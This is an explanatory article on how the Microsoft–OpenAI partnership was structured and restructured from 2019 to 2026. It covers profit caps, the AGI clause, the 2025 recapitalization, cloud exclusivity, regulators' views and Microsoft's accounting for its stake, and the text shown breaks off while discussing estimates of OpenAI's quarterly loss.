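# Satya Nadella and the restructuring of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership, 2024–2025

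## The partnership before 2024

The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership is a set of investment, computing and licensing agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, built it through three large deals between 2019 and 2023. By 2023, OpenAI ran all of its systems on Microsoft's machines, and Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models.

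The two companies then loosened those ties. Under the agreement they announced on October 28, 2025, Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 percent in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, which Microsoft (2025) valued at about $135 billion. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere, and an amendment in April 2026 removed more of the exclusivity. Whether Nadella gained or lost by these changes depends on the odd collection of rights Microsoft held at the start.

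Much of the detail is public only because a lawsuit put contracts, internal emails and sworn testimony on the record. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. He lost, as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* recounts.

### Three deals

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. It needed compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. In 2016 Microsoft supplied some at a discount in exchange for a sponsor's credit. Altman told Musk the arrangement was worth $50 million over three years, according to court exhibits reviewed by GeekWire. OpenAI switched its main platform from Amazon's cloud to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out compute and now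 also sells access to AI models. A year later OpenAI asked for far more compute to train a system for the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

Microsoft made its first large investment in OpenAI, $1 billion, in July 2019. SiliconANGLE (2019) noted that some people suspected much of it would be Azure services, but Brockman said it was cash. The same deal made Microsoft the only cloud supplier for OpenAI, so OpenAI was bound to spend a good part of the cash on Azure anyway.

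On licensing, the joint announcement from Microsoft (2019) said only that Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new technology. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling in the Musk case, lists the contract's broader terms among the facts that the parties did not dispute. Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and would have an exclusive license to commercialize one of those models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source.

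Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and obtained wider rights to commercialize the technology. It first disclosed that round publicly in January 2023, when it announced a third, much larger one. Microsoft (2023) described the new investment only as "multibillion dollar", but it was $10 billion according to the court record. Azure would now power all OpenAI workloads across research, products and developer services, and Microsoft would put OpenAI's models into its consumer and business software.

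Microsoft received a right to a share of OpenAI's profits, up to a ceiling, in return for each investment. The court's order gives the amount of each investment and its ceiling, so each ceiling can be calculated as a multiple of the investment.

| Deal | Microsoft's investment | Ceiling on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
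| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 at the start |

The three ceilings add up to $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft was aiming for the same return in planning documents from early 2023. The target therefore appears to be the contractual maximum rather than a forecast of OpenAI's earnings.

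Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, did not think profit rights were the main part of the bargain. She wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure revenue. OpenAI agreed to several terms that supported this goal. It gave Microsoft IP rights, which let Microsoft use OpenAI's models, code and products in its own business, and made Azure its exclusive cloud provider. It also accepted what the companies later called API exclusivity, which meant it could sell its models to developers only through services running on Azure. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a developer's software calls a model.) This last rule added little while Azure ran everything OpenAI did, but it would matter once OpenAI could rent computers elsewhere.

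OpenAI also paid Microsoft a percentage of certain sales, known as a revenue share, which neither company mentioned when announcing the 2023 deal. The rate was 20 percent, according to reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* summarized in December 2024. Microsoft made payments to OpenAI too. The April 2026 terms, as quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), ended those payments and limited OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

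### Why Microsoft owned no shares

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it needed for compute and talent. Because of the subsidiary's structure, which OpenAI called "capped-profit", it could not simply have sold Microsoft stock. Under the model described in OpenAI (2019), investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling negotiated in advance with each investor, and anything above the ceilings would go to the nonprofit. The ceiling for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected later multiples to be lower, and Microsoft's were.

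The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. OpenAI's duty to its charter, the 2018 document that sets out its principles, came before any duty to make a profit. Microsoft's $10 billion went into a successor company, OpenAI Global, LLC, whose operating agreement included a warning that it might never make a profit and that investors would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation.

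Hood wrote that the profit ceiling was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The court record partly supports her view. OpenAI LP's overall profit cap was above $250 billion, and investors had to reach it before the nonprofit received any of the residual returns.

Even with a generous cap, a profit right differs from a share because its payments stop at a fixed sum, while a shareholder owns a proportion of the company however large it grows. Microsoft's 27 percent was worth $135 billion at the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, and would be worth $270 billion at $1 trillion. The profit rights had a ceiling of $92 billion, before the annual increases in the 2023 portion. If those increases compound, four of them would raise that portion's ceiling from $60 billion to about $124 billion, so by the end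 of the decade the cap would have been much looser than the original figure suggests.

Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023, as British antitrust officials were taking an interest, Microsoft said it was not an OpenAI shareholder. This was technically correct. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the holding as a minority economic interest in the capped-profit company, which the nonprofit controlled through OpenAI GP LLC.

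The arrangement became a problem when OpenAI wanted much more capital. New investors wanted ordinary equity, but OpenAI could not give them a fixed percentage of the company while earlier backers held claims with different caps on returns. It first had to exchange those claims for stock at a rate the holders would accept, which it did in the recapitalization of October 2025. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that funding from SoftBank and others depended on the recapitalization. Afterwards, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders had "the same type of traditional stock", which rises in value in proportion to the company.

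Although Microsoft could not run OpenAI, it could have blocked the exchange. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, among the exhibits GeekWire reviewed, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution. These decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, later testified that these rights covered the conversion to a public benefit corporation.

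### The AGI clause

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its July 2019 post announcing the Microsoft investment, OpenAI (2019) spoke of licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The prefix reflected a term of the companies' contract from that year, which became public at the Musk trial in 2026. The contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a repost of live coverage by The Verge. OpenAI's charter uses nearly identical wording.

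Under the clause, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide whether a system OpenAI had built met the definition of AGI. Microsoft had no vote, and there was no outside check until a panel of independent experts was added to the process in October 2025. If the board declared AGI, the system would fall outside Microsoft's IP license and commercial terms. Microsoft could then accept the decision or go to court.

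Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. TechRepublic reports that the existing licenses would have ended altogether, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also writes that a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access. OpenAI's own website, in a passage quoted in Musk's complaint and reproduced by HackerNoon, said AGI was "excluded from IP licenses", which applied only to pre-AGI technology. Under that wording, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had but lost its claim to new ones, which matches GeekWire's description of a cutoff from future models. This narrower reading seems the better one. The loss would still have hurt Microsoft, because a license to older models loses value quickly when competitors have newer ones.

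The AGI clause protected the nonprofit's control over the technology, while the profit caps limited only how much money investors could take out. If OpenAI had licensed all its future technology to Microsoft, the nonprofit's board would have kept its formal authority, but Microsoft would have had the right to deploy AGI, the one system the board existed to look after. The New York Times reported that the clause was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to Heise's *General artificial intelligence*.

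Microsoft's reasons for signing are less obvious. Some of its executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, but the company was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it agreed anyway. In an email that June, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models.

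In December 2024 The Information reported that the 2023 agreement had a second definition of AGI, which OpenAI would meet only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, the sum was about $100 billion. Retellings often shortened this to AGI meaning $100 billion in profit, but the test, as Willison quotes it, was whether OpenAI's systems could generate the profits, not whether it had earned them. The retellings also left out that, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit test was added to the definition based on work and did not replace it. The Wall Street Journal's sources also described a separate category of "sufficient AGI", tied to maximum returns.

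All of this comes from reporting, not from a published term. The $92 billion in Microsoft's ceilings makes a figure near $100 billion plausible but does not show how the companies worded the clause. In 2019, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off by judging what a machine could do. If the report is right, the 2023 agreement added a profit test, so the board would also have had to show that the machine could earn Microsoft its full return. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

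### The firing of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, phoned Nadella and Scott to warn them 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and was building its AI products on OpenAI's models, but the board did not have to consult it. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors.

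Altman was back within five days. Many employees had said they would resign, and Microsoft made plans to hire them. Its lawyers prepared a new subsidiary over the weekend, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and members of his team. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion. While Altman negotiated his return, Nadella and other Microsoft executives texted him their views on possible new directors.

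Fortune saw the episode as evidence of both Microsoft's influence and its lack of control. Wetter testified that Microsoft formally had "zero voting rights." Its influence came from having a large balance sheet when OpenAI's staff wanted to leave, and nothing in the contracts guaranteed that such a situation would recur.

### Microsoft's rights on January 1, 2024

Microsoft entered 2024 with no vote on OpenAI's board and no say in whether OpenAI had reached AGI. What it did have was:

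- rights to OpenAI's profits up to $92 billion, with the largest portion due to rise 20 percent a year from January 2025;
- a license to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, excluding AGI;
- Azure's position as exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's research, products and API;
- API exclusivity, so that developers could buy OpenAI's models only through services on Azure;
- a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20 percent;
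- approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure, which amounted to a veto on any recapitalization.

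## How the contract terms changed from January 2025 to April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. Each time they published a short summary of the new terms and kept the contract private. The summaries are good evidence of what changed, but they omit many of the figures and definitions that determine how much a term is worth.

### January 2025: Stargate and the right of first refusal

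On January 21, 2025, Altman appeared at the White House with President Trump, Oracle's founder Larry Ellison and SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son to announce Stargate, a new company that would build AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. Stargate planned to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). The first equity came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. SoftBank would handle financing and OpenAI would handle operations. Microsoft was a technology partner, along with Arm, Nvidia and Oracle, but was not among the initial funders.

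OpenAI could not have pursued this plan while Microsoft was its exclusive supplier of compute. On the same day, Microsoft announced that it had given up exclusivity over new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft any new compute business before giving it to a rival. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". In return, OpenAI made a "new, large Azure commitment". Neither company disclosed its size.

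In 2024, OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to get a new data center from any other supplier. Microsoft made an exception that June for a $10 billion compute deal with Oracle, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. From January 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal instead. OpenAI had to offer it each new project first, but could use another supplier, such as Oracle, if Microsoft declined. For sites used mainly for training, OpenAI could also rely on permission Microsoft had already given. The companies did not say how quickly Microsoft had to respond or whether it had to match a rival's price, a requirement that would make the right worth much less.

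OpenAI could train a model on another company's machines, such as Oracle's, but developers' API calls to it still had to run on Azure. This API exclusivity was due to last until 2030, as were Microsoft's IP rights and the revenue share, under which each company then paid the other.

OpenAI soon bought compute from companies other than Microsoft. It signed a $12 billion deal with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and in the summer of 2025 it agreed to run services on Google's cloud. By September it had committed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle. If the companies were following the January terms, Microsoft must have either declined the Oracle business or approved it in advance, but they did not say which.

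### The negotiations of 2025

OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval for the recapitalization, and by June 2025 the talks were deadlocked. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI would give, and that OpenAI could lose up to $20 billion in promised funding if it did not finish the recapitalization by the end of the year.

The companies also disagreed about Microsoft's control over OpenAI's compute and products, and about Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI planned to buy for $3 billion. Microsoft sold a competing product, GitHub Copilot. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) describes Microsoft's potential access to Windsurf's intellectual property as the latest sticking point.

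Both sides had a threat they could use in the talks. OpenAI executives considered publicly accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*. According to Axios, this risked bringing closer government oversight to OpenAI itself. Microsoft signaled that it might walk away from the talks, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Siegler (2025). Microsoft's threat looks stronger, because Microsoft could have kept its existing contract until 2030, while OpenAI's funding depended on a deal.

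On September 11 the companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding. Their statement gave none of the memorandum's terms (OpenAI, 2025).

### The agreement of October 28, 2025

The companies stated Microsoft's 27 percent stake on an as-converted diluted basis, which counts every claim on shares as if it had already become a share. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent. In June, The Information had reported that OpenAI wanted Microsoft to hold 33 percent after the conversion. If that figure also excluded the new funding, Microsoft's stake nearly matched OpenAI's target; otherwise it was smaller.

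Microsoft did better on technology rights. Its IP rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032, two years longer than before, and covered models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The license would be exclusive only until AGI, after which Microsoft would keep its access but OpenAI could presumably license the same technology to others. Microsoft gave up any rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

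Microsoft would keep its rights to research IP, the confidential methods used to develop OpenAI's models, for a shorter period, through 2030 or until an expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Research IP also included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. For other models, Microsoft kept the architecture, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the code for running and fine-tuning them under the longer license, which also covered data center technology. Microsoft could therefore lose access to OpenAI's methods for making new models but still run and adapt the finished ones.

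OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a new panel of independent experts had to verify the declaration before it took effect. Verification would end the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to research IP. Until then, the revenue share would continue, with payments spread over a longer period.

Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The earlier contract had barred it from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Under the new contract, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, compute thresholds would apply to the resulting models. The thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they would not have constrained Microsoft immediately.

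OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could contract for new data centers with companies such as Oracle without offering Microsoft the business first. Azure was to remain the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's API until AGI, except that OpenAI could serve US national security customers on any cloud. OpenAI could also develop products with other companies and run them anywhere, unless they were APIs, which had to run on Azure. It could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria.

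### Conditions from Delaware and California

The recapitalization could also proceed only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not oppose it. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects while the new company controlled the business. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after pressure from both offices and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

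*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attached to her decision not to object. The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

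The nonprofit also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but may attend all its meetings. Within a year, the nonprofit's board must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the PBC's board.

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contains similar terms and adds ways to enforce them. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own special voting rights. The state can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense. The PBC must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every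 quarter.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board arguably did so when it fired Altman in 2023, although it had to take him back within days.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, gives a more detailed criticism. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would supervise themselves. Shareholders could also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The group still considered the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, mainly because of the safety committee's powers.

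### February 2026: the Amazon deal

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, $15 billion at first and the rest when certain conditions were met. OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, by $100 billion over eight years. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI and Amazon would also build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI developers.

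This last product tested Microsoft's API exclusivity. As VentureBeat explains, a stateless API treats each request as an isolated event, so the developer's software has to resend the whole conversation each time. A stateful system keeps the context between requests. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) says the new environment "runs natively" in Bedrock. But under the October terms, API products that OpenAI developed with third parties had to be exclusive to Azure.

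Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement the same day that the announcements changed nothing in the October terms, which had always allowed collaborations like the one with Amazon. They described Azure as the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs. The word "stateless" had not appeared in the January or October summary. Under the statement, any stateless call to OpenAI's models resulting from the work with Amazon would run on Azure. Frontier would also run on Azure, although OpenAI's announcement with Amazon had listed it among the products that its new Amazon chip capacity would support.

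The statement may have repeated a distinction already in the contract, or the companies may have agreed on a narrower reading once Amazon's money was available. The public summaries do not show which is true. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but did not sue.

### The amendment of April 27, 2026

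Two months later the companies removed most of the terms they had been disputing. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. Azure remains its "primary" cloud, and new products ship there first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

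Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. They are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI can no longer end them early.

Foley sees the amendment as official approval for what OpenAI was already doing with AWS and Google. That is true of its compute purchases, but selling the ordinary stateless API through other clouds was new. Customer demand gave OpenAI a strong reason to want this. An internal memo leaked shortly before the amendment described demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering", according to Windows Central.

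The table gives the main terms at four dates. "Not stated" means that the companies' summary for that date does not cover the point.

| Right | Start of 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | Capped profit rights | Capped profit rights | About 27 percent of shares | Shareholder, percentage not stated |
| Supplying new compute | Azure only, unless Microsoft agreed to an exception | Microsoft had right of first refusal | OpenAI free to choose, with $250 billion more of Azure purchases | Azure is "primary" cloud |
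| Selling models through an API | Azure only | Azure only, to 2030 | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, Azure first |
| IP rights to models and products | Licensed, excluding AGI | Licensed to 2030, AGI not mentioned | Licensed through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Licensed through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Research IP | No separate term published | No separate term published | Through 2030 or until verified AGI | Not stated |
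| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20 percent of revenue | Continue to 2030 | Continue until verified AGI | Through 2030 whatever the technology does, with a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Not published | Yes | Not stated | Ended |
| Deciding whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | No change announced | OpenAI declares, expert panel verifies | Not stated; no effect on payments |
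| Microsoft building AGI itself | Barred from using OpenAI's research | No change announced | Allowed, with compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's IP | Not stated |

### The AGI clause as a safeguard

The January 2025 announcement did not mention the nonprofit board's power to keep AGI out of Microsoft's license, and nothing suggests that this power changed then. The October agreement removed most of that power. Microsoft's license now covered models made after AGI, and the board could no longer decide alone that AGI had arrived. A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's revenue share and exclusivity, but Microsoft would have kept its license to the technology.

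Under the October terms, OpenAI could have kept AGI from Microsoft, but only by not selling it to anyone. A model intended only for internal use counted as research IP, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to that model once the panel verified AGI, or after 2030. The April 2026 summary does not mention research IP, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still has this option. The amendment did end the effect of AGI on payments, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

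Not For Private Gain argues that this was a real loss. OpenAI had told the public that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", a commitment the group traces to Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. As long as Microsoft's license excluded AGI, the board could have decided not to commercialize it at all if that was best for humanity. The group accepts that this power would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to go public. But in its view, OpenAI had created the commercial company only to pay for building AGI safely, and had now put the company's interests ahead of that purpose.

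Others saw the clause mainly as a bargaining tool. Fortune (2025) reported that people viewed OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI had a commercial motive to make one, since it would have freed OpenAI from an expensive partner. The reported profit test also supports this view. A system's ability to earn about $100 billion is a poor measure of whether it is safe to share, and a board that had to wait for that level of earning power might have acted too late.

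The bargaining account fits the history better, since OpenAI gave up the board's right to withhold AGI during a commercial negotiation, and there is no public sign that the board ever tried to use that right for safety. But the threat could have worked as leverage only because the contract gave the board that right, and a future board might have used it for its original purpose.

The safety committee's power to halt releases replaces part of what the nonprofit lost. It is broader than the old clause because it applies to any model, whether or not anyone considers it AGI. But it is less certain to work against Microsoft, because the published conditions do not mention Microsoft's license or say whether giving Microsoft a model for use in its own products would count as a release. The nonprofit also received 26 percent of the PBC and a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold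 within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this warrant will encourage the nonprofit to favor speed when caution would be better.

### Terms that remain unpublished

The companies have not said who sits on the expert panel, who chooses its members or what evidence the panel would need. The February 2026 statement said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not give it. The companies also have not disclosed the size of the compute thresholds, the meaning of "appropriate safety guardrails" or the period over which OpenAI must buy its $250 billion of Azure services.

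The main undisclosed terms of the April amendment are the revenue-share percentage and the total cap on OpenAI's payments. Without them, outsiders cannot calculate how much Microsoft gave up in exchange for payments that no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI's application to list its shares could have provided some of this information, but the company filed it confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports.

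## What Microsoft's filings and regulators' decisions show

Microsoft's securities filings provide some details missing from the companies' own summaries. Microsoft faces legal liability if it misleads investors, so its figures on OpenAI are more reliable than leaks. But accounting rules determine what those figures measure, and outsiders calculated some of the best-known numbers about OpenAI from Microsoft's accounts.

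### OpenAI as a competitor

In its annual report for fiscal 2024 (July 2023 to June 2024), filed on July 30, 2024, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor for the first time. It listed OpenAI among its rivals in AI, which included Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and, with Google, among its rivals in search and news advertising. OpenAI had announced a prototype search engine, SearchGPT, five days before the filing.

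Microsoft added that many of the AI companies on the list were "also current or potential partners". OpenAI told CNBC that nothing about the relationship had changed and that the two companies had always understood they would compete. They were already competing before the filing, since OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT since 2023 to businesses that Microsoft wanted as customers for Copilot, its own AI assistant.

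A competitor list is weak evidence about a business relationship, because a company that omits an obvious rival could be accused of hiding a risk, while naming one does little harm. Microsoft's 2024 list shows that it considered its overlap with OpenAI large enough to disclose, but not that the two companies had fallen out.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) for fiscal 2026 no longer names OpenAI or any other competitor. It describes Microsoft's AI rivals only as "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies), emerging competitors and open-source offerings, and still notes that many are current or potential partners. Because Microsoft also removed Amazon and Google, the change is not evidence that it stopped seeing OpenAI as a rival.

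In the same report's section on risks, Microsoft warns that its AI strategy depends partly on other companies' technology, that many of these partners compete with it, and that some are significant Azure customers. OpenAI supplies Microsoft with AI technology, competes with it, and is a significant Azure customer.

### Whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI

Three weeks before its 2024 annual report, Microsoft gave up the observer seat on OpenAI's board that it had obtained after Altman's return in November 2023. As an observer, Microsoft could attend meetings and see confidential papers but not vote. Microsoft wrote to OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that the role was no longer necessary.

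Antitrust regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom were examining the partnership at the time. The European Commission had concluded in June that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, but it was still asking about the exclusive terms. Microsoft did not cite the regulators as a reason for giving up its seat. Still, it had little to lose by doing so, because the seat carried little power and regulators could cite it as another sign of influence.

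The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at the partnership in December 2023 and decided on March 5, 2025 that it could not review it as a merger. UK law recognizes three levels of control over another company: material influence over its policy, the ability to determine that policy in practice (de facto control), and a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

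The CMA found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. It thought Microsoft's influence was strong, but that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. It gave particular weight to the January 2025 changes, which had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute.

Those changes were only six weeks old when the CMA ruled, and it might have reached a different conclusion a year earlier. The decision supports Microsoft's position that it did not control OpenAI, but it rested partly on Microsoft having just given up an exclusive right. The CMA also stressed that it had ruled only on its own jurisdiction and had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

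Microsoft's accountants reached a similar conclusion under accounting rules. Microsoft would have to combine OpenAI's accounts with its own if it had both the power to direct the activities that matter most to OpenAI's results and a significant share in the outcome. It has concluded that it does not meet this test for any such investment. Instead it uses the equity method, recording its share of OpenAI's profits or losses. Tom's Hardware explains that this method applies when an investor has "significant influence", typically with a stake of 20 to 50 percent.

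### The size and value of the stake

In October 2025, Microsoft announced a 27 percent stake in OpenAI, worth $135 billion at a $500 billion valuation. Deep Quarry, an accounting newsletter, points out that Microsoft had not previously disclosed its stake as a percentage.

Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent of OpenAI without the recent funding rounds, but OpenAI issued shares to new investors, which diluted Microsoft's stake to 27 percent. Since 27 is about 83 percent of 32.5, the new investors must have received about 17 percent of the enlarged company.

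Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI at the end of March 2026, according to Om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). By June 30 the stake was about 25 percent, and Microsoft attributes the year's decline to the recapitalization and other fundraising by OpenAI. A 25 percent stake is worth more than $135 billion if OpenAI is worth more than $540 billion.

Of the $13 billion it had committed, Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion by June 2026, only about $300 million of it after September 2025.

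### How OpenAI affected Microsoft's profits

Under the equity method, an investor starts with what it paid, adds its share of later profits and subtracts its share of losses. It does not update the figure when the market value changes. Tom's Hardware found that in June 2025 Microsoft listed less than $6 billion for all its equity-method investments combined, when its interest in OpenAI alone was potentially worth more than $100 billion.

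In July–September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, to $27.7 billion, according to Microsoft (2025). They had reduced it by $523 million in the same quarter a year earlier.

Microsoft reported net income of $38.5 billion for October–December, or $30.9 billion without OpenAI (Microsoft (2026)). The $7.6 billion difference was due to a "dilution gain" from the recapitalization, recorded in Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* for that quarter, not to OpenAI making a profit.

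An investor can record a gain when its percentage stake in a company falls. As a simplified example, suppose an investor owns 30 percent of a company with net assets of $10 billion, so its share of those assets is $3 billion. New shareholders then put in $20 billion, and the investor's stake falls to 25 percent. Its share is now a quarter of $30 billion, or $7.5 billion, and it can record a gain of $4.5 billion without having sold anything or received any cash.

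In January–March 2026, OpenAI had almost no effect on Microsoft's net income, which was $31.8 billion with or without OpenAI (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI may still have lost money, because Microsoft uses a version of the equity method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. Each quarter, Microsoft calculates what it would receive if OpenAI paid out its net assets at the values in its books, and records the change since the last calculation. New capital increases what Microsoft would receive, and losses reduce it. OpenAI was raising money that winter, from Amazon among others, which may have offset its losses in Microsoft's accounts.

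OpenAI added $5.0 billion to Microsoft's net income in fiscal 2026, after reducing it by $3.6 billion the year before. Microsoft also publishes adjusted results that exclude these effects and are a better guide to its own business. Its net income rose 31 percent in fiscal 2026 with OpenAI included and 22 percent without it. The effect was again small in July–September 2026, a gain of $207 million, according to Microsoft's earnings release for that quarter, *FY27 Q1*.

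### The estimate of an $11.5 billion loss

Several news outlets used Microsoft's accounts to estimate that OpenAI lost $11.5 billion in July–September 2025. Heise's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI*, for example, treats the $3.1 billion reduction in Microsoft's net income as 27 percent of OpenAI's loss.

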